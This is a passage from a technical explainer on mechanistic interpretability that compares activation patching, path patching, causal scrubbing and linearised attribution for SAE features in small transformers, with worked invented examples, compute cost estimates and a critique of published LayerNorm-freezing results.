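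One feature responds to "is" in religious and political text. To test whether head 4 supplies the religious context, a researcher should replace the head's output with its output on something like a cookery text. Using its output on another religious text would test whether the particular words matter, so a small effect there would not count against the context explanation.

### Testing a whole explanation at once

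Patching one path at a time identifies important paths, but doesn't show whether together they are sufficient to produce the behaviour. To test this, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues name all the paths that supposedly matter, replace the input to every other path, and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

To do this, they write the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. Take two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, the network is

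$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

where all four $x_i$ are normally the same input. Someone who thinks that $f_1$ makes no use of what $f_0$ writes can test this by changing $x_3$ to a different input and leaving the other three alone. The measure of success is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the unimportant paths replaced}}{\text{average change with everything replaced}}$$

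This is one version of circuit faithfulness. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the absolute change on each input before averaging, so that increases and decreases do not cancel. They note that Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure, a difference between averages, can hide these changes because they cancel. For a feature, its score would be the natural quantity to compare.

They applied the method to induction, a model's tendency to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after "A B ... A". In the standard explanation, one head adds information about the preceding token to B's position, and a later head uses this information to locate B when A appears again. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads. Adding more paths, mainly through first-layer heads that pass on the token at their own position,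 raised the figure to 48.6%, and also allowing matches of more than one token raised it to 55.2%. One of the two heads also seemed to have a general tendency to repeat earlier tokens, even without a matching sequence. Including the paths for this tendency raised the figure to 73.5%. The standard explanation was broadly right, but confirming that each of its parts matters would not have shown that it left out most of the effect.

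Causal scrubbing tests more specific claims, because the explanation must also state what each component computes. The researcher may then replace a component's activation with its value on any input for which, according to the explanation, the component computes the same result. Suppose someone claims that the only information head 4 passes to the "is" feature is whether the text is religious. If so, the head's outputs on a passage about Plato and a passage about fundamentalism should be interchangeable. If swapping them changes the score a lot, the head carries more information than the explanation includes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case that doesn't require claims about what each component computes.

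### An invented feature, worked both ways

The following feature is invented, and simpler than any real one. Its score is

$$S = \max(z, 0)^2, \qquad z = e + a$$

where $e$ comes from the token's embedding and $a$ from attention. Let $e = 1$ and $a = 1$. Then $z = 2$, the score is 4, and the gradient $2z$ is also 4. Multiplying each part by the gradient gives an attribution of 4 to the embedding and 4 to attention. These add up to 8, twice the score.

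| Intervention | Actual change in score | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Set $a$ to 0.5 | −1.75 | −2 |
| Set $a$ to 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Set both $e$ and $a$ to 0 | −4 | −8 |

The errors come from curvature. If $z$ changes by $\delta$ and stays positive, the new score is $(2 + \delta)^2 = 4 + 4\delta + \delta^2$. The linear estimate of the change is $4\delta$, so it is off by $\delta^2$. Halving the change in $a$ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the error from 1 to 0.25. Attribution therefore does well on small changes but may fail badly on large ones.

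Exact interventions have a difficulty too. Removing attention lowers the score by 3, and by symmetry so does removing the embedding. Together that makes 6, but the whole score is only 4. The reason is an *interaction*:

$$(e + a)^2 = e^2 + 2ea + a^2$$

The middle term, which equals 2 here, depends on both the embedding and attention. Removing either one eliminates it, so adding the two effects counts it twice. If the researcher removes attention first, removing the embedding then lowers the score by only 1. The two effects therefore can't be treated as shares of the score, even though each measurement is exact.

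Now let $e = -2$ and $a = 1$. Then $z = -1$, and both the score and the gradient are zero, so attention would receive zero attribution. Yet raising $a$ to 4 lifts the score from 0 to 4. The feature is in a *dead zone*, where small changes have no effect. Ablation can also miss this dependence, because setting $a$ to zero leaves the score at zero. An intervention reveals the dependence only if the replacement is large enough to bring $z$ above zero.

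In the other direction, from $a = 4$ back to $a = 1$, the gradient overestimates the effect. It predicts a change of −12, but the score can only fall by 4 before it reaches zero.

The same feature shows why the replacement value matters. Let $e = 1$, and suppose that $a$ is 2 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half. On an input where $a$ is 2, the score is 9. Zero ablation lowers it by 8. Mean ablation sets $a$ to 1 and lowers the score by 5. Resampling lowers it by 8 half of the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise, for an average drop of 4. None of these numbers is more correct than the others. A linear estimate predicts an average drop of 6 for both mean ablation and resampling, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

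### Activations the model never produces

In that last example, mean ablation sets $a$ to a value that never occurs. A real model wasn't trained on such values, so its response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Zero ablation has the same problem.

Resampled values only partly avoid this problem. The head really does produce the new output on some text, but the MLP receives it together with a stream from a different text, and that combination may never occur naturally. This is to some extent unavoidable, because separating two causes that usually occur together means creating a case in which they don't. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites work by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can push a model's internal states outside their usual range and activate hidden pathways.

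A matched pair of inputs keeps the disturbance small. In the experiment with numbers, replacing one number with another flagged fewer heads than adding noise did. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think this may be because the activations stayed closer to normal. They add that nobody can be certain which result better reflects the true mechanism, because the right answer isn't known.

### Components that make up for the loss

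Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the right name to the output in the IOI task. When they knocked out all three, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads that had contributed little before began copying the name instead. The researchers suspected that training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, encourages models to develop backups, but they did not establish the cause. Researchers often call such compensation self-repair.

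For a feature's causes, the strict version of path patching offers some protection. It holds every other component fixed, so nothing can step in between the head and the MLP. Ablating the head everywhere and letting the rest of the model respond offers none. If a head has a large effect along its direct path but a small one when a researcher removes it from the whole model, compensation is one likely explanation. (The head's other routes to the feature may also have the opposite effect.)

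Redundancy can still mislead path patching. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote between identical voters. Any majority is enough to explain the behaviour, so a test of sufficiency can't show that the remaining voters exist. Removing any single voter changes nothing, which might suggest that none of them matters. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with the MLPs in GPT-2 Small. The model still did well on the IOI task when they knocked out any one MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the later ones together.

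Because components interact, patching several together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two for adjacent MLP layers in factual recall, and joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher. A researcher who suspects that several heads contribute to a feature should therefore patch them as a group as well as one by one.

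It is hard to know which groups to test. Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit was complete by comparing its results with the full model's after removing the same heads from both. The results were similar when they removed heads at random or removed a whole class of similar heads. But a search for the worst case found groups for which the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference on the task. Those groups usually mixed heads of several types, and few people would have thought to test them.

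### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A researcher may want to patch a single direction within a component's activation, such as the direction of an earlier SAE feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output in the expected way through a route the model doesn't normally use.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, $(u, w)$, and the rest of the model reads only $w$. On input A the activation is $(2, 0)$, and on input B it is $(0, 0)$. So $u$ distinguishes the two inputs but is disconnected from the output, while $w$ could affect the output but never changes. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction

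$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

The patch makes B's activation match A's along $v$ and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, which gives $(1, 1)$. The value of $w$ goes from 0 to 1, and the output changes. This happens because $v$ combines a direction that carries the information distinguishing A from B with another that affects the output. The patch therefore makes it look as if $v$ passes that information on to the output, even though replacing the entire activation with $(2, 0)$ would have had no effect.

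This can easily happen in MLPs, because an MLP's second matrix maps many neurons to a narrower stream and so ignores many directions in neuron space. In GELU-1L, whose MLP has twice as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, the ignored directions span at least half of the space. On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. They found a direction in an MLP layer that appeared to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

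Makelov and colleagues argue that one can probably find such a direction in every MLP layer between two communicating components. They consider it implausible that all these layers take part in the computation. They also found a direction in the residual stream that does seem to carry the position information, and supported this with further experiments on how the model uses it. They think patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

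Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion also includes explanations that seem intuitively right, and attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

More recent evidence supports the point about training. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a linear approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the example above, patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes $w$ by −1, which cancels the +1 from the diagonal. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with an objective that rewards ever larger effects, it usually found directions with larger effects than the whole activation. Training it to match the effect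 that the model itself produces removed most of the excess. This suggests that the excess is largely due to the training objective, but Makelov and colleagues' practical warning still holds, because a larger effect from a learned direction isn't better evidence that the model uses it.

SAE features should be less exposed to this problem than DAS directions, because SAE training does not optimise for the effect of patching. But a researcher who patches thousands of SAE features and keeps the one with the largest effect brings some of the problem back. One check is to patch the whole activation too. If patching one feature has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, that effect depends on separating the feature from parts that normally cancel it. Another check, for a direction in an MLP's neurons, is to remove the part that the MLP's second matrix maps to zero and patch again.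 If the direction is illusory, most of the effect should disappear, because the two inputs hardly differ along the dormant part that remains.

### From an exact effect to a mechanism

In all of these cases, the measured change in the score is correct, but the explanation based on it may still be wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a controlled edit supports a causal claim about the edit, but explaining what the unmodified model does requires further evidence.

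For example, researchers can change a fact that a model recalls by making a small edit to the weights of one MLP layer. Earlier work found that this succeeds even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. The edit may therefore also work by opening a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

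Even when the model uses a component, patching may not show what the component contributes. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component can matter without implementing the capability in its own weights. A head that strongly affects a feature may itself detect that the text is religious, or it may only pass on what an earlier layer detected. To tell these apart, the researcher can make the head the receiver and patch earlier components into its query, key and value inputs.

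## What each method costs to run

Activation patching takes a forward pass, or at least part of one, for each component and each prompt. Attribution patching covers all components at once with two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes.

Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt, one at a time, takes 120,000 forward passes, so attribution patching needs about 30,000 times less compute. He conceded that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together (1,200 passes), then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

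Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of all components of Pythia-410M in 0.8 seconds per prompt, or 2.2 seconds with a second-order correction. Exact measurement is slow but feasible at the scale they studied. Their whole study, which included measuring the true effects, took about 25 hours on a single GPU, and its largest model had 2.8 billion parameters.

Both methods need even less compute when the target is a nearby SAE feature, because the model doesn't have to run past the feature. Direct score attribution needs one forward pass up to the MLP and a gradient through it. Strict path patching reruns only the LayerNorm and the MLP at one token. Testing all eight heads of GELU-1L on one prompt takes eight more runs of a small MLP, so linearising it saves a negligible amount of compute.

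### Searching over every edge

The savings matter much more when a researcher wants to test every edge, meaning every connection from one component's output to a later component's input. If each head, each MLP, the embedding and the output count as nodes, GPT-2 Small has 11,611 edges. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order of magnitude, $10^4$. By the same count, GPT-2 Large has 280,063 edges. That is 24 times as many, with only about five times as many heads and MLPs, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

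Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, resample-ablates these edges one at a time and removes an edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Later that year, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaced these exact interventions with a gradient estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP applies the path version of attribution patching to every edge, ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effect, and keeps the top ones. This still takes only three passes, however many edges there are.

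Syed and colleagues wanted to compare EAP with exact patching of every edge, but this required too much compute on GPT-2 Small, so they did it only for a smaller model. They also write that the number of forward passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. That seems to be an overestimate, since ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows only quadratically.

*Query Circuits* (2025) counts two forward passes per edge for ACDC and reports that the search took about 18,000 seconds (five hours) on an A100 GPU to find the circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. EAP and a variant that averages gradients over several points each took less than ten seconds. These times are for particular implementations and a 2019 model, so the ratio between the slow and fast methods, roughly 1,800, is more informative than the absolute times.

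In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), ACDC found better circuits when given more examples, but its runtime became prohibitive. The paper's own method, which finds circuits by gradient-based optimisation, was the fastest of those compared at 100,000 examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses ACDC despite its runtime, because simply keeping the top-ranked edges can leave a disconnected set that doesn't work as a circuit.

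### Scoring a vocabulary without a forward pass per token

A single backward pass computes the gradient of one number, such as a feature's activation, with respect to everything earlier in the model. This gives linearised attribution a large advantage when there are many possible causes of one feature, because patching needs a separate forward pass for each cause. When a researcher wants to know how one change affects thousands of features, a single patched forward pass gives the exact effect on all of them.

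The 2024 post says that the causal equivalent of de-embedding would need a forward pass for each token in the vocabulary (48,262 in GELU-1L), which may be prohibitive in larger models. For the direct path, however, only the MLP has to run again, because the researcher changes only the token's embedding in the stream that enters the MLP and holds the attention output fixed.

These multiplication counts are calculated from the model's dimensions rather than measured, and they leave out the prompt's own forward pass, the LayerNorm and the GELU. For one token, going from the 512-wide stream to 1,024 neurons takes $512 \times 1{,}024 = 524{,}288$ multiplications, and applying the feature's weights on the neurons takes another 1,024. De-embedding takes 512 per token, plus about a million once to compute the linearised feature vector.

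When explaining all 16,384 features, the exact method computes each token's neuron activations once and reuses them for every feature. The remaining computation per token then takes $1{,}024 \times 16{,}384$ operations for the exact method and $512 \times 16{,}384$ for de-embedding.

| What the researcher scores for all tokens | De-embedding | Exact recomputation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 26 million | 25.4 billion | about 1,000 |
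| All features, in the same context | 413 billion | 835 billion | about 2 |
| All features, each in its own context | 422 billion | 415 trillion | about 1,000 |

The linear method's thousandfold advantage for one feature shrinks to a factor of two for the whole dictionary. This SAE takes the MLP's neuron activations as input. If it took the 512-wide MLP output instead, as the GELU-2L SAEs do, the exact method would need only about an eighth more compute than de-embedding.

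The last row of the table is a major caveat. A feature that needs a Python context and one that needs a religious context may both be inactive on the same prompt, so a researcher may want to score each feature on a prompt that activates it. The features then no longer share neuron activations, so the factor of 1,000 applies again.

Even so, "prohibitive" is too strong a word for the direct path in a model this small. A modern GPU should need about a second or less for 835 billion multiplications, and perhaps a few minutes for 415 trillion. The ratio for one feature roughly equals the number of neurons, so it grows in larger models. The ratio for all features in one context stays modest, at around four if the MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

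### Longer paths and more prompts

The linear method regains its advantage on paths through attention heads. Suppose a researcher wants to know how every possible token, at each position of a 20-token prompt, would affect every feature through each of GELU-1L's eight heads. With fixed attention weights, a head's linear scores at two positions differ only by a constant factor, so the linear method needs just one de-embedding per head, or eight in total. The exact method has to treat all 160 combinations of head and position separately, because the MLP responds nonlinearly to the size of the change. For the whole dictionary in one context, the ratio of exact to linear compute rises from about 2 to about 40.

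If the new token may also change where the heads attend, or if its effect passes through several layers, rerunning one MLP is no longer enough. The exact method then needs close to a full forward pass per token, as stated in the 2024 post. A gradient still takes little compute, but it has to approximate more nonlinearities.

Using many prompts also helps the linear method, because linear scores can be averaged in either order. A researcher can average the feature vectors from 1,000 prompts and then score the vocabulary once, which gives the same result as scoring it 1,000 times and averaging. For one feature this takes about a billion multiplications. There is no such shortcut for the exact method, which has to repeat the calculation for every prompt and needs about 25 trillion. (Averaging doesn't remove the approximation error of the individual gradients, of course.)

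### When recomputing is faster

Counting passes can be misleading because passes need different amounts of compute and a GPU can run many of them in parallel. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) gives the most direct timings for SAE features. Li used two TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, each of which keeps 16 of its 32,768 features at each token. To see how the later SAE's features would change, Li multiplied the activation of one feature at a time in the earlier SAE by 0, 0.5 or 0.9, which makes 48 interventions per token position.

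Exact recomputation reruns the transformer block between the two SAEs for every intervention. Li's linear predictor takes one derivative for each of the 16 earlier features and scales it to fit each intervention. It then reselects the later features by applying the TopK rule to the predicted scores, so features can enter or leave the selection. The table gives median times in milliseconds, including setup for each method.

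| Interventions at one position | A100, linear predictor | A100, exact | Apple M4, linear predictor | Apple M4, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 34.1 | 23.3 |
| 48 | 10.3 | 2.9 | 33.1 | 29.1 |
| 192 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 41.1 | 58.3 |
| 768 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 76.9 | 165.1 |

On the A100, the linear predictor took 3.5 times as long as exact recomputation for 48 interventions, and it was still slower at 768. On the Apple M4, a laptop and desktop processor, it was first faster at 192 interventions. Peak GPU memory was almost the same for both methods at 48 interventions.

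The linear predictor spends most of its computing time on setup. Li also timed a version without reselection on the M4, which took 24.7 milliseconds to set up and then 0.16 microseconds per intervention. Exact recomputation took 12.7 milliseconds to set up and 336 microseconds per intervention. These figures imply that the version without reselection becomes faster overall at about 36 interventions, and it was faster when measured at 48. On the A100, exact recomputation of 768 interventions took only 2.3 times as long as 16, presumably because running one block of such a small model leaves much of the GPU's capacity unused.

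Li concludes that anyone who needs only the changed feature activations should recompute them. That seems right for this setting, and the case for recomputing may be even stronger than the table suggests. Li tested only 48 distinct interventions per position and repeated them to reach the larger counts, and a researcher would need a reason to want 192 different ones. But the timings cover only one block of a 70-million-parameter model. In a much larger model, fewer interventions would fill the GPU, and the time for exact recomputation should then grow more nearly in proportion to their number. Li's timings don't show at what number of interventions one method would overtake the other in such a model.

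### Training the dictionary

None of these figures includes training the SAE. Both methods need a trained SAE, so this step doesn't affect the comparison between them, and researchers who can use a published SAE can skip it. The public SAEs in Li's main comparison were trained on 8.2 billion tokens, while those Li trained used about 200 million activations. According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), training SAEs for several layers on one A100 can take multiple days.

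A transcoder is different because researchers train it specifically to avoid linearising the MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a successful training run took about three hours on one H200 GPU for most single-layer transcoders. All the training runs and parameter sweeps for one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 GPU-hours, and five transcoders on all of the model's layers took about 140 more. Circuit attribution with the transcoders took about 65 GPU-hours.

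Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of several later MLPs, cost more. *CLT-Forge* (2026) lists these training times on eight H100 GPUs:

| Model | Training tokens | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 5 h 4 min | about 41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 307 million | 17 h 35 min | about 141 |

The compute needed for training is falling. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) makes each training step up to 2.9 times faster by fixing the number of active features per token in advance, so the decoder can skip the inactive ones. But 141 GPU-hours is still a lot of compute for explaining one feature in a model with a billion parameters. It makes more sense for someone who plans to trace hundreds of features or prompts, since the training is done only once.

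### The researcher's time

For a small model, the researcher's time may well be the largest cost. Zhang and colleagues say that matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts take a lot of work to write, since both prompts must also have the same length and tokenisation. Writing them is manageable for template sentences such as those in the IOI task, but much harder for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps.

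Attribution patching needs the same matched pairs as activation patching, so it doesn't avoid the work of constructing them. Direct score attribution doesn't need pairs, because it implicitly compares each component with zero. Zero, mean and random-resample ablation don't need them either, so the need for matched pairs depends on the choice of replacement, not on whether the method is linearised.

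De-embedding needs no corrupted prompt either, but someone has to interpret the token lists. An unexpected token such as ह then needs its own test prompt. The matrix multiplication takes a fraction of a second, but writing the test prompts and interpreting the results can easily take an afternoon.

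## Where the two methods agreed and disagreed in small models

In the 2024 post, Dunefsky, Chlenski, Rajamanoharan and Nanda checked their fast linearised estimates against several kinds of intervention on GELU-1L and GELU-2L. The two methods mostly agreed on inputs where a feature fires strongly. In one case the researchers concluded that linearisation had misled them, but they based this on two numbers that measure different things.

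### Does attention matter to the `'t` feature?

Feature 10996 of the GELU-1L SAE fires on the token `'t` in words such as "doesn't" and "won't", and more weakly on misspellings such as "dont" and "didnt". De-embedding ranks `'t` first on the direct path, followed by the misspellings and by negatives such as "not".

The role of attention is harder to determine. Since `'t` almost never occurs without "don", "won" or something similar before it, reading examples can't show whether the feature needs the earlier token. Direct score attribution suggested that attention hardly matters. On one example, the attention heads contributed a total of 0.34, excluding the attention bias and the contribution from the start token (a marker at the beginning of every prompt). Head 1 contributed slightly through `'t` itself, which ranked 35th in that head's de-embedding.

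The researchers then tried resample ablation, replacing the attention output on a prompt where the feature fires with the attention output from a prompt and token where it does not. The feature's activation changed by 1.1226, more than three times the 0.34. They concluded that attention does something useful here and that linearisation was misleading. One possible reason they gave is that the ablation includes nonlinear effects of the MLP, which direct score attribution ignores.

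Gradient estimates can miss real effects. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two classes of failure that cause attribution patching to miss them. But the two numbers for the `'t` feature could easily differ even if the MLP were perfectly linear.

One reason is that the two methods use different baselines. Direct score attribution compares the attention output with zero, while the ablation compares it with the attention output on another prompt. That other output may push the score down, which is quite likely if the feature is inactive on that prompt.

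Another is the start token. In a one-layer model, the vector that the heads read from the start token is the same on every prompt, but the weight they give it varies. Its contribution therefore varies too, and the ablation includes that variation. The start token can receive a lot of attention. In a GPT-2 model that Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, examined, the first token attracted at least 30% of the attention in 55.3% of heads. (GELU-1L may behave differently, since it has only one layer.)

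Leaving out the attention bias does not affect this comparison, because the bias is the same on every prompt and cancels when one attention output replaces another. The omission would matter in a comparison with zero ablation.

The following breakdown shows how large the combined effect could be. Only the 0.34 comes from the post, and the other numbers are invented.

| Linear contribution through attention | Prompt where the feature fires | Replacement prompt |
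|---|---|---|
| All tokens except the start token | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| Start token | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.84 | −0.25 |

With these numbers, the linear method would predict that the replacement lowers the score by 1.09, very close to the measured change. The 0.34 would then be correct but irrelevant to what the ablation measures.

A like-for-like test uses the same pair of prompts to compare the measured change with Nanda's attribution patching estimate for the path, $\hat\Delta = (o_{\text{new}} - o_{\text{clean}}) \cdot v$, where $o$ is the whole attention output, including the start token, and $v$ comes from the clean prompt. If $\hat\Delta$ is near −1.1, linearisation was not misleading. If it is closer to −0.3, the MLP or LayerNorm is responsible, and one more run can separate their effects. The researcher computes $v$ with LayerNorm frozen, then repeats the ablation with the real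 MLP but keeps LayerNorm's divisor at its clean value. Any difference between this run and $\hat\Delta$ comes from the MLP's curvature, and any difference from the original ablation comes from LayerNorm.

The post reports no such test, so its conclusion about `'t` may be right but remains unproven. A test on many pairs of prompts would also show how much the result depends on the replacement, which can be a great deal. In an informal forum post, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, the two kinds of ablation identify different attention heads as the driver of a particular SAE feature. Both interventions are exact, so linearisation did not cause the disagreement.

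### Adding the feature vector to the stream

The researchers also tested whether the `'t` feature's linearised vector works on inputs other than the one it came from. They took prompts of the form "The quick brown fox [word]", added the vector to the activations entering the MLP at the last token, and measured the feature score before and after.

| Last word | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
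| "testing" | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| "test" | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 |
| "eat" | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 |
| "will" | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 |
| "dont" | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 |

Adding the vector raised the score every time, and "test" with the vector scored about as high as "dont" without it. So the direction found on one strongly activating example also activates the feature on words unrelated to negation.

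The gain from steering was more than twice as large for "dont" as for "testing", and it rose steadily with the score before steering. If LayerNorm and the MLP were linear, the gain would be $v \cdot v = \lVert v \rVert^2$ on every prompt. The researchers expected the gain to vary in something like this way, because inputs that activate the feature resemble each other more than they resemble other inputs.

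The experiment does not show how accurate the linear estimate was for any of the five words, because it did not compare each gain with $\lVert v \rVert^2$. It also lacked a control, such as adding a random vector of the same length, to show how much of the gain is specific to this direction. A random vector would probably not raise the score on all five prompts, however.

### Injecting features from the first layer

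A test on GELU-2L comes closer to measuring the accuracy of individual estimates. It used a feature that reads the second MLP and represents the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary. The researchers added the decoder directions $d_i$ of the first MLP's SAE to the residual stream one at a time, just before the second MLP, and compared the changes in the feature's score with the linear coefficients $v_1 \cdot d_i$.

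On the prompt `{'name': '`, where the later feature fires strongly, the coefficients predicted the changes very well. On `{'name': testing testing`, where it doesn't fire, the measured changes were smaller and the researchers judged the approximation "not effective at all".

The coefficients come from a gradient on a strongly activating example and appear to be the same in both tests. If so, the second result shows only that the vector doesn't transfer to the silent prompt. A new gradient taken on that prompt might still predict the effects of small changes there. But a researcher who wants to know what would switch the feature on needs to consider large changes, and a gradient at a silent input may be near zero in every direction, as in the dead zone of the earlier invented example.

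There were only two prompts, though each gave thousands of measurements because the SAE has 16,384 features. The good result on the first prompt also depends on the size of the change. Adding a single decoder direction probably disturbs the model less than removing attention entirely or replacing one token's embedding with another's.

### Removing the embedding or attention

The broadest test covered all five features. For each one, the researchers took the 200 examples with the highest activation and another 200 spread evenly across the range of activations. On every example, they set the output of either the token embedding or an attention sublayer to zero and measured the change in the feature. They compared these changes with direct score attribution, once with the vector from differentiating through LayerNorm and once with LayerNorm frozen.

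Here the baseline is zero for both methods, so the comparison is much fairer than the one for `'t` and resample ablation.

| Feature | Agreement when differentiating through LayerNorm | Agreement when freezing LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| `('` in Python code | Strong | About the same |
| "it is" | Strong | None |
| `'t` | Good | Noticeably worse, especially on the evenly spread examples |
| "is" in religious and political text | Decent, but weaker than for the features above | Noticeably better on the evenly spread examples |
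| Opening quotation mark in a Python dictionary (GELU-2L) | Decent on the top 200 | Somewhat better on the top 200 |

The two methods generally agreed more on the top examples than on the evenly spread ones, and the drop was sharp for the dictionary feature. This was the only feature tested that comes after two MLPs, so the drop is some reason to worry about deeper models, but one feature isn't enough to show whether depth caused it.

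For `'t`, attribution and ablation agreed well when the researchers differentiated through LayerNorm and both methods compared with zero. Since `'t` is the supposed example of linearisation failing, this agreement makes the mismatch in baselines a more plausible explanation. Linearisation could still have failed, because a good correlation over hundreds of examples is compatible with a bad estimate for attention on one of them.

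A high correlation is a fairly weak form of agreement, because the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the true effect. It supports using attribution to rank examples or components, but it is little evidence that an estimated contribution of 0.34 is accurate.

A further problem in the one-layer model, GELU-1L, is that each example supplies about one independent prediction, although two components are tested. Differentiating through LayerNorm makes the contributions of all components add up to zero. Apart from the positional embedding, which encodes a token's position, the only components before the MLP are the token embedding and attention, so the attribution to attention is roughly the attribution to the token embedding with its sign reversed. A correlation that pools both components may largely reflect that removing the token embedding lowers the score much more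 than removing attention does.

The choice of features limits what one can conclude from these tests, which don't give an error rate for SAE features in general. The researchers picked the `('` and dictionary features because they were among the first frequently firing ones in their dictionaries. They picked "it is" and `'t` after an audit that looked for features tied closely to a single token, and the contextual "is" feature largely at random. Features tied to one token are probably easier than average for the linear method, because much of the explanation lies on the direct path. Four of the five features also come from the same SAE on the same one-layer model.

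### Freeze LayerNorm or not?

In the zero-ablation results, freezing LayerNorm did better for two features, differentiating through it did better for two, and there was little difference for the fifth. These results don't support the post's recommendation to freeze LayerNorm where possible.

The recommendation rests mainly on another experiment with the `'t` feature. The researchers computed its linearised vector on the prompt "The quick brown fox doesn't" and again on the five prompts from the steering test. They then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

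| Last word | LayerNorm frozen | LayerNorm differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| "testing" | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| "test" | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| "eat" | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| "will" | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| "dont" | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Freezing gives a much more consistent vector, especially on inputs that don't activate the feature. The difference surprised the researchers, who had expected LayerNorm to have little effect on direction, as it had in Dunefsky and Cohan's tests.

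Their minimum cosine similarity of 0.998 compares two treatments of LayerNorm on one input, whereas each number in the table compares two inputs under one treatment. A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 3.6 degrees. If changing the treatment turned each vector by no more than that, the angle between the vectors for two inputs could change by at most 7.2 degrees. For "testing" it changes from about 39 to about 72 degrees, so changing the treatment must turn at least one of the two vectors by 16 degrees or more. The earlier result therefore does not carry over to this feature and model.

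A method could, however, return nearly the same vector on every input and be wrong each time. The "it is" feature, number 4542 in the GELU-1L SAE, shows how far consistency and accuracy can diverge. It fires on "is" after "it", often with punctuation before that. With LayerNorm frozen, de-embedding gave a sensible list of tokens for the direct path, with "is" first and "are" second. The prompt ". It are" did activate the feature slightly, with a score of 0.151. With LayerNorm differentiated, most of the top tokens made no sense, although "Is" came second. Yet the differentiated vector agreed closely with zero ablation, while the frozen vector lost all agreement with it.

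There is a plausible explanation for this. Differentiating removes the part of the vector that is parallel to the current stream. If the embedding of "is" makes up much of that stream, "is" will almost automatically get a low score. The capitalised token "Is" has a different embedding and can still score highly. The frozen vector doesn't have this problem, so it is better for finding which tokens could replace "is". But it ignores how LayerNorm rescales the rest of the stream after a large component is removed. Setting the whole attention output or the whole embedding to zero in a one-layer model removes such a component.

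This would make freezing a reasonable default for de-embedding but a risky way to estimate the effect of removing a large component. The explanation is at best incomplete, because it doesn't account for the contextual "is" feature, where freezing agreed better with ablation.

Baroni and colleagues later measured the error from freezing LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small. They removed one attention head's output at a time from the final residual stream and recorded the change in the model's score for the correct next token. Only one LayerNorm and a matrix lie between that stream and the scores, so freezing it is the only approximation. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the frozen estimate missed the true effect by 49% of its average size, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as expected.

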